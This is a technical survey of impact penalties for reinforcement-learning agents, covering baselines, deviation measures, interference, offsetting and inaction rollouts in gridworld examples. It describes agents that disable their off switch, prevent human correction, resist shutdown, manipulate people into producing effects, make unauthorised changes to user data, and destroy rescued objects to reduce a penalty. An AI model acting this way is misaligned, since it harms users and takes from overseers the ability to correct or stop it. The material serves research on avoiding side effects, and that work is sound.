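# Choosing baselines, deviation measures and auxiliary goals for impact penalties

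## What an impact penalty is and what its designer must choose

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward, and it grows with the agent's measured effect on its environment. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task does not require and its reward does not cover. Most of the research is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The designer specifies the task by writing a reward function, and anything that function leaves out does not affect the reward.

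The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment effectively gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a major disruption. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the world already tends to reflect what people prefer.

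Penalising every change equally would be too crude, though. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) pairs the vase example with that of an agent whose task is to make an omelette. A broken egg is as irreparable as a broken vase, but the robot can avoid breaking the vase by walking a few extra steps, while the agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A useful penalty should prevent avoidable damage and tolerate damage that the task requires.

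Language-model agents that work with office software make comparable mistakes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on the same 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, using a program to compare every change they made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. For example, a model might cancel a whole series of meetings when the user asked to cancel one. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of them came from ambiguous requests, where the model guessed instead of asking; without those tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. The models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer their makers' newest. The benchmark also counts breaches of permission whether or not they do harm.

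Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trace this concern to older work on side-effect penalties. They propose labelling each tool as pure, read, write or destructive, and requiring the user's confirmation before any destructive call. This works as long as somebody can write the labels, just as the benchmark works because somebody wrote down the authorised changes for each task. An impact penalty is meant to limit side effects without anyone having to write such a list.

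### States, actions and values

Papers on impact penalties usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). At time step t the world is in a state sₜ. The agent takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the world moves to a next state with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, and gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ.

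The value of a state is the most discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from there on:

V(s) = max over π of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The value of an action is the same quantity when the agent's first action is fixed and it acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(next state) ]

The no-op, written ∅, means doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Suppose a robot is two moves away from a goal cell that gives a reward of 1 on entry, with γ = 0.9. Moving towards the goal has Q = 0.9, because the reward arrives on the second move. Waiting one step first has Q(s, ∅) = 0.81. The difference of 0.09 measures how much moving changes the robot's prospects of reaching the goal, compared with doing nothing.

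V and Q are always defined for some reward function, which need not be the task's. If the designer computes V for a different goal, such as putting flowers in the vase, the result is the attainable utility of that goal, meaning the most reward the agent could still obtain if it started pursuing that goal now. Several of the best-known penalties consist of differences between such values.

### The general formula

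With a penalty added, the agent maximises

reward = task reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state)

or, with the time steps written out as in Krakovna and colleagues,

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

The task reward r is what the designer wrote to describe the job. The baseline state s′ is the state that the actual state is compared with. It may be the agent's starting state, or the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

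Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward a designer intends into a part about the task and a part about how to treat the environment whatever the task. Designers find the task part fairly easy to anticipate, since they built the agent for that task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, and the penalty term is a coarse substitute for it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, still use the same form, scoring each of an agent's candidate actions by its utility minus λ times its deviation from a conservative baseline action.

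One λ can protect the vase and still permit the omelette, as an example with invented numbers shows. A robot earns 10 for reaching its destination and loses 1 per step. The straight path takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, for a total of 6, while the detour takes 6 steps, for a total of 4. A cook earns 20 for an omelette that uses three eggs and 0 for leaving the eggs alone. Let d be the number of broken objects, counted once.

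| λ | Through the vase | Around the vase | Make the omelette | Leave the eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The robot still does better by breaking the vase if λ is below 2, and the cook does better by making nothing if λ is above 20/3, or about 6.7. At any λ between those values, both agents behave as the designer would like. A single weight works here only because the robot gives up 2 units of reward to save the vase, while the cook would have to give up 6.7 per egg. The formula doesn't distinguish breaking eggs on purpose from breaking a vase by accident. If the omelette's reward were 5 instead of 20, no single weight would work for both agents, because the cook would stop cooking at any λ above about 1.7 and the robot would still break the vase at any λ below 2.

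### Why a fixed constraint is too rigid

A designer can instead forbid irreversible damage outright. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) does this for agents that are still learning how their world works, such as a robot helicopter that cannot recover from a crash by itself. The method allows only policies that would let the agent return to its home state with at least a chosen probability δ if its operators recalled it.

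Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a second policy to return the environment to its starting condition. Before the agent acts, the method checks the action's Q-value under this reset policy. In the simplest case, that value is the probability that a reset will succeed. If it is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. In a small grid environment, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task.

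So the constraint works when the task itself is reversible. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that some policy can reset the environment from at least one of the reachable states with maximum reward. Making an omelette breaks that assumption, because every state that contains the omelette also contains broken eggs. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make the omelette, however high the reward. Loosening the threshold doesn't help, because the probability of a full reset is zero after breaking either an egg or a vase, so any threshold that permits one permits the other. Constraints remain a good tool for designers who know exactly what the agent must avoid. With a penalty, the agent can still make an exception if the task reward is large enough.

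### Keeping options open for a corrected reward

A second argument for penalties doesn't depend on the present state of the world being good. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the fact that designers seldom get a reward function right at the first attempt. It treats reward design as a game played in rounds. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers notice and correct what has gone wrong, and the agent optimises the new version.

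Suppose a faulty reward sends a factory robot to the wrong place. The designers can fix the reward and lose only a little time. If the faulty reward instead leads the robot to break an expensive machine, the fix comes too late, since the corrected reward may well require the machine. Nobody knows beforehand what the corrected reward will be, but a broken machine would interfere with many goals, probably including the right one. An agent that keeps many goals attainable therefore has a fair chance of keeping the right one attainable. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument that doesn't depend on a faulty reward. People will later want other tasks done in the same environment, and an agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it.

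Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model the agent at first knows only a probability distribution over possible true reward functions, and at each step there is a fixed probability p that a human reveals the right one. Until that happens, the agent does best by maximising

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · E[ V(s′) − V(s) ]

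with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here R̄ is the average of the possible rewards, s′ is the state that a do-nothing policy would have reached by now, and the expectation runs over the possible reward functions and over any chance in where that policy leads. This is the general formula again, with p/(1 − p) as the penalty weight and lost attainable utility as the deviation. For instance, let the true goal be either flower arranging, worth 10 with the vase and nothing without it, or sweeping, worth 10 in both cases, with equal probability. Breaking the vase lowers the average attainable utility from 10 to 5. If p = 0.1, the agent pays 5/9, about 0.56, at every step until the human speaks up.

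The derivation assumes that the agent can't influence when the correction comes, but in a shared environment it might be able to. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own ability to reach goals may prevent people from correcting it, which would defeat the purpose of keeping options open.

### Where the idea came from, and what it leaves open

The side-effects problem resembles an older problem in logic, the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of one formula for painting an object and another for moving it. From these alone, nobody can deduce that an object painted blue and then carried into the garden is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Stating every such non-effect takes almost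 M × N extra axioms for M actions and N properties. Logicians have more or less solved that technical problem, but the designer of a reward function faces a similar practical one, which is how to specify everything the agent should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues noted the similarity in a footnote and proposed an "impact regularizer", which would compare the present state with the initial one, or the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) wrote the objective as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R the impact and μ the weight, and took as its baseline a world in which nobody had ever successfully switched the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues then separated the baseline from the deviation measure, so that each could be varied on its own to see which produced a given misbehaviour.

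Neither choice is obvious. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that whatever an agent does or refrains from doing rearranges particles across all possible futures, so the world with the agent never quite matches the world without it. The designer therefore has to decide which differences matter, by picking either features of the world to track or auxiliary goals, which are reward functions separate from the task's and used only to measure impact. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add the agent's model of the world as a further component, since the penalty should cover effects that the agent can predict and not the chaotic consequences of every small movement. The designer also has to set λ without knowing beforehand what side effects the agent will come across.

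A poor choice of baseline or deviation measure can give the agent new reasons to misbehave. Krakovna and colleagues attribute one such fault, magnitude insensitivity, to the deviation measure, and two, interference and offsetting, to the baseline. A magnitude-insensitive measure gives the same penalty for breaking one egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. An agent interferes when it stops events it did not cause because they would raise its penalty, as when it takes food away from a person who is about to eat it. It offsets when it undoes its own effects to return to the baseline, even if those effects were the point of the task. For example, a robot might rescue a vase from disposal, receive its reward and then throw the vase away.

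## Interference and offsetting under the starting-state and inaction baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Under this baseline, s′ₜ = s₀ at every step, so the penalty grows as the world drifts away from that state. This works well when only the agent changes the world. In most environments, things also change by themselves, and the agent is penalized for events it didn't cause. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose hands leave their starting position whatever the agent does. A penalty that the agent can't influence is harmless, because it lowers the score of every policy by the same amount. But an agent that can stop the clock has an incentive to do so, because that reduces its penalty.

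### The sushi belt

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld to isolate this fault. The agent moves one square at a time and earns its reward by reaching a goal square. After each of its actions, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a human at the end of the belt eats it. The agent can reach the goal without touching the sushi, or it can step into the dish's square on the way and push the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so the task reward is the same either way.

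The penalty gives the agent a reason to take the food away. Once the human has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that has sushi in it. Suppose the dish has four possible conditions: at the start of the belt, halfway along, on the counter, or eaten. All four are reachable at the beginning, but only "eaten" is reachable after the meal, so a measure that averages lost reachability over the four conditions gives 3/4. If the agent moves the dish to the counter instead, it can still put it back halfway along the belt or let the human eat it. Only one condition is lost, and the measure gives 1/4. With λ = 4, taking the food away reduces the agent's penalty by 2 units of reward at every later step.

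The belt runs only one way, so the dish cannot return to its original position in either case. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, is therefore at its maximum whether or not the human gets to eat, and the agent gains nothing by interfering. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these experiments, says the measure avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". If the agent could put the dish back exactly where it started, the cruder measure would reward interference too.

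### A formal definition of interference

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. It starts from a baseline policy π′, such as always doing nothing, which stands for the default course of events. An auxiliary reward r_aux is whatever the designer adds to the task reward to limit side effects; an impact penalty is the case r_aux = −λ · d. The next step is to set the task reward to zero everywhere and to work out what each policy π would then collect:

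W_π(s₀) = E[ r_aux(s₀) + γ r_aux(s₁) + γ² r_aux(s₂) + … ]

An interference incentive exists if some policy π_int does better than the baseline policy:

W_π_int(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

When the agent has no task, it has no legitimate reason to depart from the default. If departing still increases its total reward, the increase comes only from the auxiliary reward.

The simplest version of their own method fails this test. It rewards the agent for being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which consists in reaching some goal state:

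r_aux(s) = λ(1 − γ) · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if its goal lies n steps away, or 0 if the agent can't get there. Take a world with two states, x₀ with the sushi on the belt and x₁ with the sushi eaten. By default the world passes from x₀ to x₁ and never returns, but the agent can hold it in x₀. There are two possible future tasks, reaching x₀ and reaching x₁. From x₀ their values are 1 and γ, and from x₁ they are 0 and 1. Both policies collect the same amount in the first state. After that,

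- the default policy collects γλ · F(1)
- the interfering policy collects γλ · [F(0) + γF(1)]

The interfering policy therefore scores higher than the default policy whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). If γ = 0.9 and the two tasks are equally likely, the interfering policy scores 0.855λ and the default policy 0.45λ. At this γ, letting the human eat is better only if the future task that needs the sushi eaten is more than ten times as likely as the one that needs it whole.

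Under the starting-state baseline, the deviation is zero in x₀ and positive in x₁, so an agent scores 0 if it freezes the world and less than 0 if it lets the meal go ahead.

### The assumption that the world is already in order

According to Turner and colleagues, every baseline rests on an assumption about how the environment came to suit the correct reward function. The starting-state baseline assumes that the environment already suited that function when the agent arrived, which would be a reason to keep it as it was. Amodei and colleagues relied on the same idea when they expected side effects to be bad on average.

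*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the best argument for inaction. People have usually been acting in a place long before a robot arrives. If Alice has lived for years in a room with a fragile vase in the middle, and the vase is whole, she has presumably been taking care not to break it. In a room that somebody has kept in order, doing nothing looks like a sensible default.

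Their method tries to recover Alice's preferences from the room. The designer supplies a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and a model of how the world works. The algorithm assumes that Alice acted for some number of steps before the robot came, and that she mostly chose the better actions by her own lights. It then looks for the reward weights θ that make the observed state most likely, adding up every history that could have produced it:

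p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

The robot then maximises a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the reward its designer specified. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain why only some features are informative. An intact vase is evidence of a preference because it stays whole only if somebody takes care not to break it. Dust on the vase isn't, since it settles there whatever Alice wants.

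Two of the test rooms show problems with trying to preserve the starting state itself. In one, a toy train runs along a track. A robot penalized for any change from the starting features immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot with the inferred reward left the train alone, since no particular train position helped to explain the state of the room. In the other room, the train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery every ten steps, and Alice had already used one of her two batteries. Both the starting-features penalty and a relative-reachability penalty treated using the second battery as a side effect. When the specified reward didn't mention the train, robots with either penalty let it run down, while the robot with the inferred reward replaced the battery. A comparison with a single starting state can't represent a routine like Alice's, which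 somebody has to keep going.

The sushi restaurant fits the same description. People arranged it quite deliberately, and they arranged it so that the food gets eaten.

Inferring preferences from the state of the environment can also miss preferences that people haven't acted on. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a robot that infers Alice's wishes from a messy room will find no wish for tidiness, even if she has just told it to clean. The inference would also miss the preference for oxygen in the air, because humans did nothing to put it there.

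Plain penalties did better than the inferred reward in another test room, where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The unbroken vase revealed almost nothing about her preferences, so the robot with the inferred reward broke it, while the robots with penalties walked around it. Krakovna and colleagues also expect the inference method to interfere in changing environments, because it too relies on the starting state. The toy train result is only weak evidence against this, because nothing irreversible happens in that room unless the robot causes it.

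### The inaction baseline

The inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing since the start, so the baseline changes as the world does. After ten steps, the penalty compares the actual state with the one the world would have reached in ten steps of inaction. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the designer now assumes that the processes already under way at the start will arrange the world well if the agent leaves them alone.

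In the restaurant, the human eats the sushi at the same moment in the baseline as in reality, so the deviation is zero and taking the dish away can't lower it. The same reasoning applies to every deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome. An agent that does nothing stays on the baseline and incurs no penalty at any step. Since deviations are never negative, no other policy can score higher when the task reward is zero, so the agent has no incentive to interfere.

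Krakovna and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their future-task reward after adding a baseline to it. With the baseline, the agent gets credit for a future task only up to the level an idle agent would have reached, which in a deterministic world is min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)). An agent that saves the sushi gets no extra credit, because the idle agent would have had no sushi to use.

This is harder when events are random. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk into the room and knock over a vase. The agent should not interfere when this is going to happen, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. Comparing its state with an average over both possibilities achieves neither. The agent needs to compare its state with the particular course of events that was going to occur. In a simulation, a designer can make this comparison possible by rerunning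 the simulation with the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to do it outside a simulation.

The baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a model of good conduct. Doing nothing can end badly, but the agent did not cause that outcome, so it doesn't count as a side effect. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for impact rather than a value against which to judge performance.

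The penalty therefore also penalizes the agent for useful changes. In an example from Shah and Krasheninnikov, a robot asked for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because making coffee has an "impact" on the water and the coffee machine.

Some interference also remains that the formal definition doesn't cover, because that definition concerns an agent without a task. When an agent has a task, people respond to what it does, and none of those responses occur in the baseline. Suppose a robot carries a parcel in from the doorstep and its owner starts to unpack it. In the baseline the parcel is still outside and sealed, so the unpacking adds to the robot's penalty, and the robot would do better by keeping the parcel shut. If the task reward were zero, as in the formal definition, the robot would never have fetched the parcel and the problem wouldn't have appeared. Turner and colleagues'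 stepwise inaction baseline, which restarts the comparison at every action, is intended partly to allow for such responses.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

The better-known weakness of the inaction baseline is offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in 2018, again using a conveyor belt, this time carrying a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent should take the vase off the belt, which earns it a reward, and then stay put.

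Suppose, with invented numbers, that rescuing the vase earns a one-time reward of 10. The episode lasts ten steps, and the vase would break on the third if nobody touched it. Let λ = 0.5, and let d be 0 when the vase is in the same condition in reality as in the baseline (on the belt in both, or broken in both) and 1 otherwise. The agent rescues the vase on the first step and can then either keep it safe or put it back on the belt.

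| Step | Vase in the baseline | If the agent keeps the vase safe | Reward minus penalty | If the agent puts it back | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on the belt | off the belt | 9.5 | off the belt | 9.5 |
| 2 | on the belt | off the belt | −0.5 | on the belt | 0 |
| 3 | broken | off the belt | −0.5 | on the belt | −0.5 |
| 4 | broken | off the belt | −0.5 | broken | 0 |
| 5–10 | broken | off the belt | −3 in all | broken | 0 |
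| Total | | | 5 | | 9 |

The agent has its reward after the first step and cannot lose it later. From then on, it is penalized for every step on which its vase is whole and the baseline's vase is broken, so it can end the penalty by breaking the vase.

Changing λ alone doesn't help. Keeping the vase safe is worth 10 − 10λ and putting it back is worth 10 − 2λ, so putting it back scores higher at every positive λ. For λ between 1 and 5, the agent would rather not rescue the vase than rescue it and keep it safe, yet it still rescues the vase and then destroys it. The designer gets the right behaviour only if putting the vase back reduces the agent's reward. If the reduction is 1 unit, the agent leaves the vase in safety as long as the penalty it would avoid, 8λ, is less than 1, so λ must be below 0.125. The longer the episode, the more penalty the agent can avoid by putting the vase back, and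 the smaller λ has to be.

Lindner and colleagues attribute the fault to how designers write task rewards. A designer usually rewards the event that signals success, here the vase leaving the belt. The consequences of success, here a whole vase, are often the reason for the task, but nobody can list them all, so most carry no reward. The penalty still applies to these consequences, and no reward balances it.

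Arbital's *Low impact*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, lists offsetting among the difficulties to expect if people ask a powerful AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The page measures impact as the expected distance between the outcome of the AI's policy and the outcome if the AI did nothing. The patients die if the AI does nothing, so after curing them, the AI could reduce its measured impact by making sure they die anyway. Offsetting can also cause new harm because, as Naiff and Goel observe, the agent has a reason to reverse what it did long ago, even though people may since have made decisions that depend on it.

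The starting-state baseline happens to give the right result for this vase because the vase was whole at the start. But it can still encourage offsetting. In a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. If a robot earns a single reward for carrying a box across the room and keeps running afterwards, it can reduce its penalty under either baseline by carrying the box back.

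One remedy is to change the task reward instead of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, not just on completion. If the agent in the table earned 1 for each step with the vase off the belt, instead of a single reward of 10, keeping the vase safe would be worth 5 and putting it back would be worth 0. They consider this reasonable to ask of the designer, because specifying a task includes specifying which effects are part of it.

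Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward for finished states that is high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent pursue those states regardless of side effects. Second, many tasks have no distinct finished state, because reward arrives gradually. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection seems the most serious, because preventing a broken vase this way makes the agent harder to correct.

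### Penalising only irreversible changes

Changing the deviation measure can also remove the incentive to offset. Suppose the penalty counts only reachability that the agent has lost compared with the baseline, and ignores how long it takes to reach a state. An agent holding the rescued vase can still put it on the belt and let it break, so it can reach every state the idle agent can. The penalty is therefore zero from the first step on, and offsetting would not reduce it.

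Both conditions are necessary. If reachability falls by a factor of 0.99 per step, for instance, and the rescued vase is four steps from being broken, then the broken-vase state has a reachability of about 0.96 from the agent's position and 1 from the baseline. This shortfall is small, but it is penalized at every step, which is enough to make offsetting worthwhile if the agent loses no reward by moving. The incentive to offset also returns if the measure counts gains in reachability as well as losses. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* points out that taking the vase off the belt lets the agent reach more states, because all the states with an intact vase stay reachable. A measure of absolute differences counts this gain as impact until the vase is broken.

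This remedy has two weaknesses. It removes the agent's reason to smash the rescued vase but gives it no reason to spare the vase, because the vase is broken in the baseline and breaking it incurs no penalty. The designer also gives up any penalty on changes that somebody could reverse with effort. For example, a robot could move all the furniture into the hallway without penalty as long as it was able to carry everything back.

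### The same belt with different objects

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe the vase environment as a variant of the sushi environment, with a different object on the belt and no goal square. In both, a belt carries an object towards an end where it will be destroyed, but people want the sushi to reach that end and the vase to be saved. The starting-state baseline favours saving both objects, while the inaction baseline favours letting both reach the end once the agent has collected any reward for a rescue. Each assumption about who arranged the world is right for one object and wrong for the other, and the belt's movement doesn't indicate which. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) rejects both baselines for similar reasons and adopts the stepwise inaction baseline instead. It rejects the starting-state baseline because it penalises the agent for changes the agent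 didn't cause, and the inaction baseline because the effects of one action keep adding to the penalty.

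## The stepwise baseline, delayed effects and wanted offsetting

The inaction baseline encourages offsetting because the agent is still penalized for a rescue long after it has collected the reward. To prevent this, Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which restarts the comparison at every step. The baseline state s′ₜ is the state that would hold at step t if the agent had taken the no-op instead of its latest action, aₜ₋₁. Both histories include all of the agent's earlier actions, so those actions can't add to the difference between the two states.

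In the conveyor belt example, with the same reward of 10 for rescuing the vase and λ = 0.5, the stepwise baseline gives the agent a penalty of 0.5 for the rescue on the first step. If the agent then stands still, the vase is off the belt both in reality and in the baseline, so there is no further penalty and the agent ends with 9.5. If it puts the vase back, the vase is on the belt in reality but off it in the baseline, so the agent receives another penalty of 0.5 and ends with 9. Under the inaction baseline, the totals were 5 for standing still and 9 for putting the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the stepwise baseline penalizes each transition only once, when it earns its reward, so the agent has no later penalty to avoid.

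Under the stepwise baseline, as under the inaction baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty in a deterministic world, so an agent without a task can't gain by interfering. The penalty also depends only on the previous state and the action, so the problem remains a Markov decision process and standard learning algorithms still apply. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses this simple form of the baseline, measuring an action's effect as Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) and penalising only harmful changes.

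The stepwise baseline also helps when people respond to what the agent does. Once a robot has carried a parcel indoors, the parcel is indoors in the baseline too, and its owner unpacks it in both cases, so the robot no longer has a reason to prevent the unpacking. But a comment on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, an early discussion of these baselines, warns that an agent that isn't penalized for human reactions has an incentive to manipulate people into producing the effects it wants. A robot that would be penalized for throwing out a box could leave it where its owner is sure to throw it out or, if it were capable enough, build a second machine to do the job.

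### Effects that arrive later

A comparison that goes back only one step misses delayed effects. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is in the air in the actual state and in the agent's hand in the baseline, but it is whole in both. At the next step it is falling in both, because doing nothing at that point would not stop the fall. It then breaks in both when it hits the ground, so a measure that counts broken vases finds no difference at any step.

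A measure based on attainable utility would do better here, because as soon as the agent releases a vase it can't catch, it can no longer achieve any goal that needs the vase. A vase that the agent could still save but won't is a harder case. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt, and the vase will fall off the end two steps later. The agent could still lift it off, so the attainable utility of having an intact vase hardly changes. If the agent then does nothing, the vase breaks both in reality and in the baseline, so again there is no penalty.

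The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compares them. The vase is broken two steps into the first rollout but whole in the second, where the agent never put it on the belt. The agent is therefore penalized for putting the vase on the belt, the action that caused the difference.

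Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step. This is simple to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole future, with less weight on distant steps. If s₀ = s, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states of the rollout that starts from s, the rollout value is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V(s₀) + γ V(s₁) + γ² V(s₂) + … ]

V can be the attainable utility of some auxiliary goal or the reachability of some state. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The deviation measure then uses the difference between RV(s′) and RV(s) where it would otherwise have used the difference between V(s′) and V(s). In a deterministic world, a program can compute the sum step by step, since RV(s) equals (1 − γ)V(s) plus γ times the rollout value of the next state under inaction. (The recursion printed in the paper multiplies the second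 term by an extra 1 − γ, which doesn't match the sum.)

For the vase on the belt, let V be 1 as long as the agent can still have an intact vase, however long that takes, and 0 once the vase is broken. The rollout from the actual state gives V = 1, 1, 0, 0, …, so RV(s) = (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². The rollout from the baseline state always gives 1, so RV(s′) = 1. The difference is γ², or 0.81 if γ = 0.9, whereas the comparison without rollouts gave 0. If the vase takes n steps to break, the difference is γⁿ. At n = 20, this is 0.12 with γ = 0.9 but 0.82 with γ = 0.99, so the discount factor determines how much delayed damage adds to the penalty.

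Rollouts also penalize the agent for people's predictable reactions to its actions. The robot is penalized for the unpacking when it carries the parcel in, because the owner unpacks it in one simulated future and not in the other. It is penalized only once, so it still has nothing to gain by keeping the parcel shut. Rollouts require a model of the environment, or at least of what happens while the agent does nothing.

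### The off switch

Turner and colleagues calculated how much a one-step comparison can miss. In their example, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch on the first or second step. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. If the agent disables the switch on the first step, the attainable utility of this goal is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

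If the agent does nothing on the first step, it will in fact shut down, because nothing in its task leads it to disable the switch later. Attainable utility, however, assumes an agent that pursues the auxiliary goal from now on, and such an agent would disable the switch on the second step. Turner and colleagues therefore put the value of doing nothing first at γ/(1 − γ), the same stream of reward one step later. The one-step penalty for disabling the switch, before the penalty weight comes in, is

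1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

Shutdown has a value of 0 under this goal, so comparing with shutdown gives a difference of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.996, the default in their experiments, that is 250, so the one-step comparison captures 1/250 of the effect. It may capture none, because the agent is still running while it waits. If the agent also collects the reward for that step, the two values are equal and the penalty is zero.

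A rollout removes the mistake by keeping the simulated agent passive for several steps before the comparison. By then, the agent that disabled the switch is still running, with a value of 250, and the agent that didn't has shut down, with a value of 0, so the difference is 250. Using the discounted rollout value gives a difference of 249. The baseline rollout starts with one state in which the agent could still disable the switch, which has a value of 250, and every later state has a value of 0, so RV(s′) = 0.004 × 250 = 1.

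The gridworld experiments support this. An agent that learned without a model, and so compared single steps, disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. Raising λ above 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then also never ended an episode by reaching its goal. An agent that planned with rollouts up to the ninth time step did not disable the switch.

### The open door

With rollouts, the agent receives the whole penalty for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion. This is a problem if the agent can still prevent the effect afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door on its way out, which takes one more step.

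Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the shop and −1 for each action, and λ = 4. For the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the deviation is 1 if the vase ends up broken in the rollout from the actual state but not in the rollout from the baseline state. For the inaction baseline, the deviation is 1 if the vase is broken now but would be whole if the agent had stayed at home.

| Action | Stepwise, door left open | Stepwise, door closed | Inaction, door left open | Inaction, door closed |
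|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | −5 | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| Close the door | | −1 | | −1 |
| Walk to the shop | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. The penalty is calculated as if the agent does nothing afterwards, so it is λ whether or not the agent goes on to close the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, and walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door would only take an extra step, so the agent does not do it at any penalty weight. It leaves the door open when λ is below 8 and stays at home when λ is above 8. Under the inaction baseline, the agent closes the door at any λ above 1.

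The result is worse if the measure counts gains as well as losses. Closing the door then incurs a second penalty, because it saves a vase that would break if the agent did nothing at that step.

Victoria Krakovna's LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) gives a more alarming version. An agent drives a car along a straight road, and once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed by default. A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead, where there is also a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking would probably incur one.

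Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline in their earlier paper. In the later one, they recommend returning to the inaction baseline, because only comparing outcomes with inaction from the start of the episode reliably gives the agent a reason to prevent delayed damage.

### Which effects belong to the task

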